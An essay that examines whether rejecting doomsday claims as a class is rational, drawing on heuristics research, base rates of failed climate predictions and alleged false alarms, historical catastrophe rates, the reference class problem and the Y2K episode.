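# Is It Rational to Dismiss Doomsday Claims as a Class?

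## The rule and the standard for judging it

A doomsday claim is a prediction that civilisation will collapse or that humanity will die out. Religious prophets, scientists and political movements have made such claims, and more recently so have some of the people who build artificial intelligence. The predicted causes include divine judgement, famine, nuclear war, engineered disease and machines that escape control. The reasons given for these claims range from very bad to quite good. Warnings of lesser harm, such as a flood or a bad influenza season, are alarms rather than doomsday claims.

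Many people reject doomsday claims without looking into them. They usually point out that the world is still here, that earlier prophets were wrong, and that a fair number of those prophets gained money or followers. Their rule of thumb, the dismissal rule, is that a person may reject a doomsday claim because it is a doomsday claim, without examining its particulars. Much of the rule's appeal is that people can use it without knowing anything about volcanoes, viruses or computer science. For the same reason, expertise in those subjects cannot settle whether the rule is a good one. The rule has to suit the run of claims that its user is likely to meet, and it may suit one run and fail badly on another.

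### Belief, attention and action

A person who dismisses a doomsday claim may mean that it is probably false, that it is not worth examining, or that nobody should act on it. These are the belief, attention and action versions of the rule, and each needs different evidence.

The difference is clear on an invented island that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist, describes in "Heuristics That Almost Always Work", an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. A queen rules the island, and its volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting in any given year. A few signs come before an eruption, such as a slight change in the colour of the lava, but only experts can read them. An islander who hears that the volcano will erupt this year, and knows nothing else, can reject the claim with 99.9% confidence, so the belief version does very well here. Yet over the 500 years the story covers, the chance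 of at least one eruption is about 39%, and in the story the eruption kills everyone. The 99.9% figure is not enough to decide what precautions the queen should take. Whether she should pay people to watch the lava depends on their wages and on how reliable the signs are. The decision to keep boats on the beach depends mostly on the price of boats, and she might sensibly keep them without consulting an expert.

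The versions also lead to different conclusions in other cases. A claim can deserve a careful look but no action, if every available remedy is worse than the risk. A claim can also have a fair chance of being true and still not be worth a particular reader's time, because the reader lacks the training to tell a good argument from a bad one and would hold the same opinion after a month of study. This is a respectable defence of the attention version, but it rests on the reader's limits and has little to do with the failures of past prophets. It also doesn't apply to a government, which can hire someone with the training.

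In practice, people slip from one version of the rule to another. A speaker might list failed prophecies, which are evidence about what to believe, and conclude that some research budget is a waste of money, which is a claim about what to do. The list is relevant to the budget, since a lower probability of disaster makes both study and precaution worth less. But how much less depends on costs, which the list doesn't cover.

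### A rule and its surroundings

Psychologists call a rule of this kind a heuristic, meaning a simple rule for judging or deciding that leaves out part of the available information. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, describe a classical view that people who use heuristics save effort but make more errors. They reply that nobody can know this in advance, and that we have to observe how well a heuristic works in an uncertain world.

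The idea behind that reply goes back to Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s introduced the term "bounded rationality" for the reasoning of people with limited information and limited power to compute. Simon compared the mind and its environment to the two blades of a pair of scissors, since studying only one blade won't show how scissors cut. In 2007 the psychologists Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, set out a research programme based on this idea to study ecological rationality, the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which people use it. In one of their examples, organ donation, only 28% of Americans become potential donors, against 99.9% of French people. A researcher could test personalities and moral attitudes in both countries without finding out why, because most people in both seem to follow the same rule of sticking with the default. French law makes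 donation the default, while the law in most American states does not.

A closer relative of the dismissal rule is "trust your doctor". A patient who follows it accepts advice without examining it because of who gives it, much as a user of the dismissal rule rejects a warning because of the kind of warning it is. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, name three conditions under which the patient's rule fails:

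- Doctors order tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. In one survey of 824 American specialists at high risk of litigation, 93% said they did so.
- Doctors earn more from treatments that the patient does not need.
- Doctors do not understand health statistics. Of 32 professional HIV counsellors in Germany, only one could give a low-risk client the correct probability of infection after a positive test.

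All three are facts about doctors that a patient may have no way of seeing, so the rule can go from good to bad without the patient noticing. Similarly, whether it is a good rule to dismiss doomsday claims depends on who issues the warnings and what dangers exist. If most warnings come from the ignorant or the self-interested, and real dangers are very rare, a person who dismisses them all will seldom be wrong. Whether the present world is like that is an empirical question.

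### Why leaving information out can help

A simple rule saves time, and it can also be more accurate than a method that takes everything into account. Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate this in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009) with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They took random samples of 30 observations and fitted curves to them, from nearly straight lines up to degree-12 polynomials, which can bend many times. The more bends a curve could take, the more closely it fitted the 30 points in the sample. But degree-4 curves best predicted the temperatures on days outside the sample, and the error grew as the degree moved further from 4 in either direction. The more flexible curves predicted worse because they had fitted chance variation in the sample as well as the seasonal pattern.

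Statisticians explain the pattern by splitting the error of a prediction into parts:

Total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the gap between the truth and a method's average answer across many samples. Variance measures how much its answers differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the error that no method can remove. A flexible method has little bias, but when data are few and messy its variance can be very large, and a cruder method may then predict better. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial example in which the true curve was of degree 3. A degree-2 curve predicted better than a degree-10 curve, even though only the degree-10 curve could have matched the true one.

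The crudest method is to give the same answer whatever the data. *Bounded Rationality*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a forecaster who always predicts 7 because 7 is a lucky number. Such a forecaster has zero variance and, in most settings, a very large bias. The dismissal rule works the same way, except that it always answers "no". Its variance is also zero, so its accuracy depends on how large its bias is.

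Two more imaginary islands show what that depends on. On both, the volcano erupts once in 1,000 years on average, and the lava changes colour in one year out of every 100. A watcher reports a 10% chance of eruption in those years and no chance in the rest. On the first island, the colour change is unrelated to eruptions, and the true chance is 0.1% every year. On the second, the true chance is 10% in years when the colour changes and zero otherwise. The average squared errors below leave out the noise, which is the same for everyone on a given island.

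| | Watcher who reads the lava | Neighbour who always answers "no chance" |
|---|---|---|
| Colour means nothing | about 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Colour is a real sign | 0 | 0.0001 |

The two volcanoes erupt equally often, but the neighbour beats the watcher by a factor of about a hundred on the first island, while on the second the watcher is exactly right every year and all the error is the neighbour's. Even on the second island, nine of every ten alarms are false, and there is a 59% chance that five in a row will be, a run that would take about 500 years to observe. A string of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that the watcher's warnings are uninformative.

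Squared error also counts guessing too high as no worse than guessing too low by the same amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that people sometimes care which way they miss, as William Tell did when aiming at the apple on his son's head. With a different measure of loss, bias and variance combine differently. The statistical case for simple rules is therefore about accuracy, and it supports the belief version of the dismissal rule much better than the action version.

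A sharper objection applies to accuracy itself. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, proved that two well-known heuristics are mathematically equivalent to Bayesian reasoning with an infinitely strong prior. A prior is what a reasoner believes before seeing the data, and an infinitely strong one makes the reasoner ignore some or all of the information in the data. They then tested priors ranging from infinitely strong to almost absent on 20 datasets that earlier researchers had used to show the merits of heuristics. On all 20, priors of intermediate strength beat the tallying heuristic, which counts reasons for and against without weighing them. They concluded that a reasoner does better to give information little weight than to ignore it.

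For doomsday claims, this suggests starting from deep scepticism but still hearing the particulars and letting them shift it somewhat. But Parpart and colleagues deliberately set aside limits on time and computing power, which are the only reason for the attention version. Their theorem is therefore no argument against a reader with 20 alarming books and one free evening leaving most of them unopened.

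### Where one reason is enough

Much of the research on ecological rationality examines which environments suit which rules. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list the features that researchers have found to matter, including how predictable the outcome is, how many past cases there are to learn from, how much the clues overlap, and how much the clues differ in value.

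How unequal the clues are bears most directly on the dismissal rule. The best-studied heuristic of this family, take-the-best, is a way of deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. The user checks clues in order of reliability, such as whether the city has a football team in the top league, and stops at the first one that separates the pair. Across 20 studies, it predicted more accurately than multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing many factors together, while using an average of 2.4 clues to regression's 7.7. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain that stopping early loses nothing when, for example, each clue outweighs all the later ones combined.

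The dismissal rule rejects a claim as soon as it is identified as a doomsday claim. Anyone who relies on the rule assumes that this one fact outweighs everything else they could learn, such as who is making the claim, how the disaster would happen, what measurements support it, and whether the claimant's rivals agree. That is a safe assumption about a street preacher who names a date, but a very bad one when several observatories have independently plotted an asteroid's orbit and found that it meets the Earth's.

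Scarce and noisy data also favour simple rules. The dismissal rule meets this condition better, because evidence about the end of civilisation is extremely scarce and noisy. Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig (2021) object to the common assumption that people can always measure uncertainty and express it as a number. Unlike a lottery, many real situations have no known odds, and nobody can even list everything that might happen. Researchers in this tradition consider heuristics especially well suited to such situations. But declining to calculate a risk does not show that it is small, because if nobody can defend an expert's estimate of 10% for a catastrophe, nobody can defend 0.1% either.

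Another difficulty is that claims come from people, who respond to how others treat them. The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in 2003 that simple rules break down among competitors who adapt, and that catching a liar is a different sort of problem from catching a ball. Hertwig and colleagues answer that opponents are harder to predict than nature is, and that simple rules cope best with unpredictability. They point to a computer tournament that pitted ten strategies against one another in 969 environments. But the games were one-shot, meaning that players interacted only once, whereas prophets and their audiences deal with each other for years. Over that time, a movement can learn to present its doomsday claim as something more modest, and a manufacturer with a dangerous product can learn to call its critics doomsayers. The reply to Sterelny largely does not address this slower kind of adaptation.

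### Right 99.9% of the time

A doomsday claim may be true or false, and people may heed it or dismiss it, which gives four outcomes.

| | The danger is real | The danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| People heed the warning | They avert or soften the disaster, if their measures work | False alarm: they pay for precautions they did not need |
| People dismiss the warning | Miss: the disaster finds them unprepared | False alarm that costs them little or nothing |

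When real dangers are rare, nearly every case falls in the right-hand column, so someone who dismisses everything will score very well, whatever happens in the left-hand one. In the 1880s, for example, Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 regions of the United States and reported that 96.6% of them were correct. A critic, G. K. Gilbert, pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored more than 98%. Yet Finley knew something about tornadoes, and saying "no tornado" every time requires no such knowledge. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that Finley improved on chance by 36% on a measure that corrects for lucky guesses. Always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero on that measure.

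Alexander's essay makes the point with a security guard at a pillow shop. Every so often the guard hears a noise and checks for robbers, but it is always the wind. Eventually he stops checking and stays with his crossword, and he is right 99.9% of the time. Alexander observes that he is also no more useful than a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. The guard would give the same answer if robbers were in the building, so the owner, who already knew that robberies were rare, learns nothing by asking him. Alexander's list of rules that almost always work includes the belief that a given threat will not destroy the world.

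A useless guard wastes a salary, but Alexander thinks the larger harm is false confidence. Suppose a citizen is 99.9% sure that some threat is empty, then consults several experts who all say they have looked into it and found nothing. The citizen becomes 99.999% sure, which cuts the remaining chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. If the experts were privately relying on the same rule of thumb, they added no new information, and the citizen should not have become more confident. On the volcanic island, the queen makes things worse after each false alarm by punishing the honest expert who raised it and promoting the advisers who were sure nothing would happen, so only those advisers are left by the time the earth shakes.

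These are parables, and Alexander does not count how many real experts behave like the guard. His explanations for why they might (laziness, fear of embarrassment, and careers that favor people who never raise false alarms) are plausible conjectures. He does not want people to discard such rules, and writes that readers who are easily taken in by odd ideas should cherish the rock. He objects to people who consult it in secret and report the result as an investigation. Someone who openly uses the dismissal rule, saying "I haven't looked, but these things are usually wrong", misleads nobody. Whether that person is also acting sensibly depends on how much effort it would take to look and how much harm a wrong dismissal would do, a question the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took up in a reply to Alexander.

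So the rule's hit rate cannot decide the case for or against it. Judging the rule also requires knowing which predictions were counted and whether each one that failed to come true was false to begin with. The harm from each kind of error matters too, since missing a real danger at the pillow shop loses the money in the till, while missing one on the island kills everyone there. It also matters who is harmed. Another of Alexander's characters, a port-town weatherman, never predicts hurricanes. The merchants love him because he never tells them to cancel a voyage, and when a hurricane does come they help to clear his name, although many other people have died. Finally, the environment may have changed. The record comes from past claims about past dangers, so anyone who applies the rule to a new technology is assuming that the new claims resemble the old ones in the respects that made the old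 ones false.

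## Choosing the class and counting past failures

The measured failure rate of doomsday claims can change completely depending on which claims are counted. The past cases to which someone compares a new claim are its reference class, and the share of them that turned out true is the base rate. Two researchers collected predictions of climate apocalypse and found that every prediction whose date had passed was wrong. Another pair collected 88 health and environmental scares that critics had dismissed as false alarms, and concluded that only four clearly were. Neither figure is exactly the base rate someone needs to apply the dismissal rule.

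### Forty-eight expired predictions

In *Apocalypse now?*, a study of how people communicate forecasts of climate catastrophe, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 predictions going back to the first Earth Day in 1970. Their university, Carnegie Mellon, reported in a press release, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), that all 48 predictions that had expired by the end of 2020 were wrong.

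According to the dataset's notes, Rode and Fischbeck (2019) compiled *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* by searching the internet for "apocalyptic" scenarios put forward by public figures and working from the text of the original statements. That is a sensible way to study public talk about climate, but it doesn't produce a random sample of warnings. They found that about 43% of the forecasts didn't mention uncertainty about the date, and that these tended to have more search results than the others, so a collection built from internet searches probably overrepresents confident forecasts.

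Scientists referred to uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while non-scientists did so in less than half of theirs. The data can't show that the scientists' forecasts were more accurate, because every expired forecast from either group failed.

Hedging changes what counts as a failed forecast. If no collapse happens by 2000, that refutes someone who announced one but not someone who gave it a one-in-ten chance. If all 48 forecasts had been independent warnings of a one-in-ten chance, about five should have come true, and the probability that none would is 0.6%, so the forecasters would still look bad. If each had instead warned of a 2% chance, 48 failures in a row would be unsurprising, with a probability of 38%. Many people would want to be warned of a 2% chance of apocalypse.

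The 11 predictions made before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away. Rode and Fischbeck take this as a sign that the apocalypse is always about 20 years off, and a date that keeps receding is a reason for suspicion. All 48 expired predictions failed, but most of them had short deadlines. At least 37 must come from the later group, so they were made for dates no more than roughly two decades away. The 31 predictions still open have later dates. The failures are therefore weaker evidence about a warning about a catastrophe 50 years away.

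Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can observe the outcome of a truly apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. This doesn't apply to every forecast on their list, since people could survive the collapse of an ecosystem and record it.

### How much 48 failures can prove

Suppose that each of the 48 predictions had the same unknown chance *p* of coming true, and that the outcomes were independent. The probability that all of them would fail is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 48 times. Statisticians set a 95% upper bound by finding the value of *p* at which this probability drops to 5%:

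(1 − *p*)^48 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/48) ≈ 6%

If the true rate were higher than 6%, at least one prediction would very probably have come true. Dividing 3 by the number of failures gives a quick approximation of this upper limit.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, not an estimate of the rate. The traditional formula for an estimate is Laplace's rule of succession. After *s* successes in *n* trials, it puts the chance of success next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With no successes in 48 trials, that is 1/50, or 2%. The rule assumes that before seeing any data, a person considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, and so gives the first doomsday claim an even chance of being true. Hardly anyone starts with that view. If someone starts at 1%, and holds that opinion as firmly as if they had already seen one success in 100 cases, then after 48 more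 failures they should be at 1/148, or about 0.7%. The 48 failures add only a little to the scepticism this person started with.

The confidence people express in conversation ("these things never happen") would require a far longer record. It takes about 3,000 independent failures to bring the 95% bound down to 0.1%.

The 48 failures were not independent. According to the press release, the biologist Paul Ehrlich and then-Prince Charles were serial forecasters, and Charles repeated a lapsed prediction with a new date. If one person makes the same mistake five times, that is evidence of only one mistake.

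Different people can also repeat the same mistake. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, describe almost 900 publications on a supposed breast cancer cell line that was really a skin cancer line. Nearly 250 of them appeared after other scientists had conclusively identified the error in 2007. Anyone who treated those papers as separate pieces of evidence about breast cancer would have been badly misled.

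Climate forecasts can share a premise in the same way. In *The Apocalypse Machine Rolls On*, Pielke (2025) argues that a single scenario, RCP8.5, dominated climate research for more than a decade and led to apocalyptic portrayals of the future, although it is now widely recognised as implausible. Pielke has campaigned against its use for years, and RCP8.5 can't explain predictions from the 1970s. Still, if a scenario is wrong, every forecast that depends on it is likely to be wrong too.

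The next table gives the bound and Laplace's estimate for different assumptions about how many of the 48 failures were separate. It is a rough guide, because related predictions usually overlap only partly.

| Separate predictions among the 48 | 95% upper bound | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 6% | 2% |
| 24 | 12% | 4% |
| 12 | 22% | 7% |
| 6 | 39% | 12.5% |

A looser bound means that the record rules out less, not that doomsday claims are more likely to be true. Anyone who puts the chance at 0.1% must therefore have other reasons, which may well be good ones. For instance, past failures count heavily against a new prediction that uses the same discredited premise, but much less against one that rests on something else.

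### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of regulation often complain that governments act against dangers that turn out not to exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked this complaint against the critics' own examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false positive, meaning a needless regulation. Most of the cases came from a small number of works.

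A case had to pass two tests to stay on it. Regulators must have taken measures against the suspected risk, and later science must have shown, with a confidence of at least 67%, that the risk was not there. Hansen and Tickner sorted the 88 cases as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
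| People raised an alarm but regulators took no action | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false positive | 4 | Warning labels on saccharin |

The other three genuine cases were the 1976 American campaign to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu, American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease came back. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) had identified the same four cases in an earlier journal article.

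Only four of the 88 accusations of overreaction survived Hansen and Tickner's strict tests, and the count depends heavily on those tests. The tests exclude the warning that the MMR vaccine causes autism, because no government restricted the vaccine. Most people would call that warning false, since large studies found no link, and it did some damage because fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner also exclude a scare about coffee and pancreatic cancer for the same reason. This makes sense in a study of regulation, but someone deciding whether to believe the next health scare needs to count groundless warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them.

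The tests also favor the warnings over the critics. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it harmed certain sensitive mountain forests, although the American assessment the paper cites found that most forest ecosystems were not known to be affected. A warning can count as real when it is only partly right, but it counts as false only if we can be highly confident that it was wrong. The paper also rejects the claim that people overreacted to nuclear power, partly because nuclear electricity was expensive. Expense is a sound reason not to build a plant, but it has nothing to do with whether the plant is dangerous.

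The share of false alarms depends on how the cases are counted. If every case outside the "real" row eventually proved groundless, 68% of the 88 would be false alarms. If only the 28 real risks and the four genuine false positives count, the share is 12.5%. The authors acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and print the full list so that others can try.

The way the cases were chosen could bias the count in either direction. A list compiled from critics' complaints should be full of false alarms, so the fact that so few held up as false alarms weakens the critics' case. But people write books about scares that are still in dispute, so the list may leave out scares that everyone agreed were silly and then forgot.

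The first volume of the agency's series, *Late lessons from early warnings*, covered only real dangers that governments had neglected. Its editors invited industry to send in examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter to fill that gap, and concluded that the fear of false positives is "misplaced". An environmental agency would find this conclusion convenient, which is a reason to check how the cases were sorted. That check found the weak points above, but the agency's interest does not show that the 28 real risks were false alarms.

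Nearly all the 88 cases are alarms about particular products and pollutants, so they are weak evidence about predictions that civilisation will end. They are better evidence about the people who dismiss alarms. At least 28 times, critics cited a real danger as an example of needless fear.

### Counting disasters instead of predictions

Another approach is to count disasters instead of predictions. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, using Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters. Since 1500, 11 events have each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. Deadlier events are rarer in rough proportion, so the rate for events killing 10% is about 0.2% a year. If those rates continue, the chance of at least one event in the next 25 years is about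 40% for those killing 1% and 5% for those killing 10%.

Steinhardt warns that the older records are probably incomplete, which would make the true historical rate higher. However, the world has been much calmer since about 1960, and better food production may have made famine permanently rarer. The 2% figure is therefore only a fair starting point.

Losing 1% of the world's population today would mean more than 80 million deaths, which is still far short of doomsday. The record disproves the idea that nothing terrible ever happens, but it doesn't show that civilisation is likely to collapse. Extending Steinhardt's pattern to the death of everyone gives a probability of 1 in 5,000 a year, but no event on the list comes close to that size, so we can't tell whether the pattern holds at that scale.

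Steinhardt's other reference class is the extinction of species. The fossil record suggests that a typical species has about one chance in a million of dying out in a given year. But between roughly 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, about 34% of mammal species disappeared, compared with about 4% expected at the usual rate. The risk for a mammal species in that period was closer to one in 100,000 a year. Which of these figures, if any, applies to humans today depends on whether we are more like a typical species or like one facing a new threat, as mammoths did when human hunters first arrived.

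A rate of disasters also can't show whether warnings are any good. A prophet who predicts a catastrophe every year, in a world where one happens in 2% of years, is wrong 98% of the time but warns of every catastrophe. Steinhardt did not record whether anyone had predicted the 11 events, and Rode and Fischbeck did not look for disasters that came without a forecast. To judge the dismissal rule properly, someone would have to match forecasts with disasters, including the unpredicted ones, for the same period and the same kind of danger.

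### Coffee, trains and electricity

In ordinary argument, people usually cite a single past case rather than a count. Debates about artificial intelligence have produced many such comparisons. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a prominent sceptic about its dangers, has compared restrictions on the spread of AI models to a ban on the printing press, TechCentral.ie reports. Others similarly argue that fears about AI will prove groundless because kings and queens once feared coffee, which turned out to be harmless.

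But people have also worried about dangers that proved real, and overlooked others. Tobacco killed a great many smokers before most people took the danger seriously, and lead in petrol poisoned children. A story about coffee supports dismissal only if groundless panics are more common than ignored dangers, and the story doesn't show whether they are. Nobody seems to have counted both across all fields. Hansen and Tickner come closest for one field, and their result hardly supports the coffee argument.

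An example chosen to make a point is little evidence of how often scares are groundless. Suppose a person considers it equally likely that 90% of scares are groundless and that only 50% are. If they draw one scare at random from a complete list and it proves groundless, the probability of the 90% answer rises from 50% to 64%. But if a friend who wants to make a point searches the list for a groundless scare and finds one, the probability should stay at 50%, because the friend could have found one in either case.

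The same objection applies to people on the other side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, has described how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows that experts can be wrong when they call something impossible, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong. They are right about perpetual motion machines, for instance.

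The fear of coffee isn't a very good example of a groundless fear. Rulers worried less about the drink than about the coffeehouses, where they thought, correctly, that people would plot revolution. Also, nobody was predicting the end of the world.

That last problem is common. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". Victorian doctors did speculate that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and drive passengers mad, and newspapers ran alarming stories about railway lunatics. The fear of electricity was better founded. In New York in 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in a tangle of overhead wires in public view, and residents demanded that the companies put the wires underground. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, then tried to frighten people about his competitor's alternating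 current.

These were all alarms about injury, madness or death by electric shock. Nobody appears to have proposed a way for trains or electricity to wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, though it would be easy to overlook an obscure sermon or pamphlet. People have made doomsday claims about other machines. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he believed it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But a list of failed doomsday claims that includes trains, electricity and coffee is padded with claims that nobody appears to have made.

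### Rival classes

The experts who advised President Ford on swine flu in 1976 also had a reference class. Until then, as Hansen and Tickner recount, a new strain of influenza had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. The virus also resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. The experts recommended vaccinating everybody, and about 40 million Americans got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came. The rule "always heed a warning about a new strain" had a perfect record until it failed in 1976, much as the dismissal rule has now. If that record consisted of, say, four epidemics, Laplace's rule would have given a fifth a probability of five in six, leaving a one in six chance of a false alarm.

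Anyone who had placed the same warning in the class of health scares, or of government schemes that enrich drug companies, would have started from a very different base rate. Some critics in Congress did hint that the vaccine makers stood to gain. Climate warnings are also hard to classify. In Rode and Fischbeck's class, none of the expired forecasts came true. Yet a writer for openDemocracy compared 20-year-old forecasts by the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, with respected economic forecasts over the same period, and found the climate forecasts surprisingly accurate. A prediction of disastrous flooding by some date, based on an IPCC projection of sea level, belongs to both classes. According to the release on Rode and Fischbeck's work, forecasts of the physical climate have much solid science behind them, and forecasters more often go wrong in predicting how a physical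 change will affect people, who can adapt. This suggests dividing the prediction, with the IPCC's record as the base rate for the rise in sea level and the record of Rode and Fischbeck's class as the base rate for the catastrophe.

Philosophers and statisticians call the choice of class the reference class problem, and no formula solves it. Widening the class adds cases, which reduces the variance of the estimate, but many of those cases may be too unlike the new one to be relevant, which can bias it.

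A usable class is one that a person could have defined before knowing how any of the cases turned out. "Moral panics" fails this test because people use the phrase only for fears they already consider groundless, which makes the failure rate 100% by definition. "Ignored warnings" has the opposite defect, since people use it for warnings that proved right. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* could not have shown how often warnings are right, because its editors had chosen only cases of real danger. A class should include both the warnings that came true and the ones that failed, and its cases should predict harms of similar size, so that a claim about extinction isn't grouped with a claim about hair dye.

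None of the counts in this section meets all of those conditions for doomsday claims. They support a low starting estimate, because human extinction has never happened and dated predictions of collapse have a poor record. But before looking at a claim's details, a careful person could defend estimates from well under 1% to several per cent. The count is enough for a decision that would be the same anywhere in that range. Otherwise, finding out what the claim is based on would be more useful than arguing over which class is the right one, which is unlikely to settle the matter.

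## Sorting false predictions from averted, premature and partly correct ones

Rode and Fischbeck counted all 48 expired climate predictions in their sample as wrong because the catastrophe had not arrived by the date given. But a catastrophe can fail to arrive on time for several reasons. There may never have been any danger, or people may have heeded the warning and averted the disaster. The catastrophe may still be coming, or a smaller harm may have occurred in its place.

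The reason a prediction failed matters because a person deciding whether to heed a warning wants to know how often such dangers are real when nobody acts. For that purpose, a warning about a disaster that people averted counts as correct. If just one of the 48 predictions had been of this kind, Laplace's estimate would double from 2% to 4%. Anyone whose prediction failed has a motive to say the disaster was averted, so that claim needs a test.

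| Result | Test |
|---|---|
| The danger was not real | People who were equally exposed but took no precautions came to no harm |
| People averted it | They removed a specific cause, and harm appears where that cause remains |
| It is not yet due | The warner named a date, dose or other condition in advance, and the world has not reached it |
| A smaller harm occurred | The harm has the predicted kind and cause, but not the predicted size |

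False and averted predictions are easy to confuse. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) shows this with a parable in *The last word on Y2K*. Just before the year 1000, a rumour spreads in a German town that the new age will bring rats, and a few turn up in the town hall basement and the stables. The town hires rat preventers at great expense. The date passes without rats, and the city fathers demand to know what they paid for. They can't tell from an empty basement whether the preventers kept the rats away or were never needed. They would learn more by checking whether rats came to a similar town nearby that hired nobody.

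### The millennium bug

Arthur was writing about Y2K, a computer fault. Early programmers had written years with two digits to save storage space, and many machines were therefore going to read 2000 as 1900. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who led the US Senate's inquiry, as saying in June 1998 that the result might be "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession. For most people who worried about it, Y2K was an alarm and not a doomsday claim, but a smaller group expected the end of the world as we know it.

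Engineers found real faults. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, lists many of them. The British Ministry of Defence discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. A Swedish nuclear utility set a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler tried the same test at a car plant in 1997, the security system stopped anyone from entering or leaving. About one in ten of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K consulting business, so he had a stake in the matter, but anyone could test for such faults by setting a system's clock forward.

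Some tests also showed that faults could be rare. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 of them used dates, and 4% of those, or about three controllers, had faults. Much of the fear concerned chips buried inside lifts, power stations and aircraft, which nobody could replace in time. In late 1998 forecasters expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the end of 1999 the forecast was 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high, and the doomsday version of the claim had depended heavily on it.

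Some systems failed anyway. The Senate committee lists a boiler pump failure that left 8,900 people without heat in Russia's far east, and an Italian court system that erased its data for 1999. The committee could not verify every incident or prove that Y2K was the cause. Thomas counts 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, while the committee's entries for American and Spanish plants describe only minor faults. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

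The worst recorded harm from the millennium bug happened in a hospital laboratory. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reports that software at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield produced 150 incorrect prenatal test results and nobody noticed for four months. The hospital told women at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome that their risk was low. Four of them gave birth to babies with the condition, and two others had late abortions.

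The main evidence that people overstated the Y2K danger comes from countries that did little about it. The economist John Quiggin (2004) points out in *The Y2K scare* that Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and that the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. A British business group advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year, but those countries had no serious failures either. Even the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the worldwide repairs and considered them a triumph, conceded that late starters had so far fared no worse.

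The Center estimated each country's spending per telephone line, as a rough stand-in for spending per computer. The figure was $318 in Sweden, $195 in the United States, $97 in Italy and $2 in Bulgaria. On this measure Italy is a poor example of a country that did nothing. But the figures cover only 1999, and American organisations spent only about $34 billion of their estimated $134 billion total that year. The figures therefore probably understate how much more the Americans did.

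Defenders of the repair programme reply that the late starters benefited from other people's work. Automated tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two in 1996 to a few cents. Early starters had already learned which devices mattered, and multinational companies had fixed their plants abroad. Poorer countries also had fewer computers to go wrong. Quiggin answers that Italy had plenty of computers, and that countries with old equipment should have suffered most. If Italy's cheap approach worked so well, he adds, Australia could have copied it instead of spending an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars.

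This is a good argument against much of the spending, but a weaker argument against all of it. Somebody had to build the tools and test the devices before anyone else could benefit. A supplier can correct a common program once and send the correction to every user, but a bank that wrote its own accounting system has to make its own repairs.

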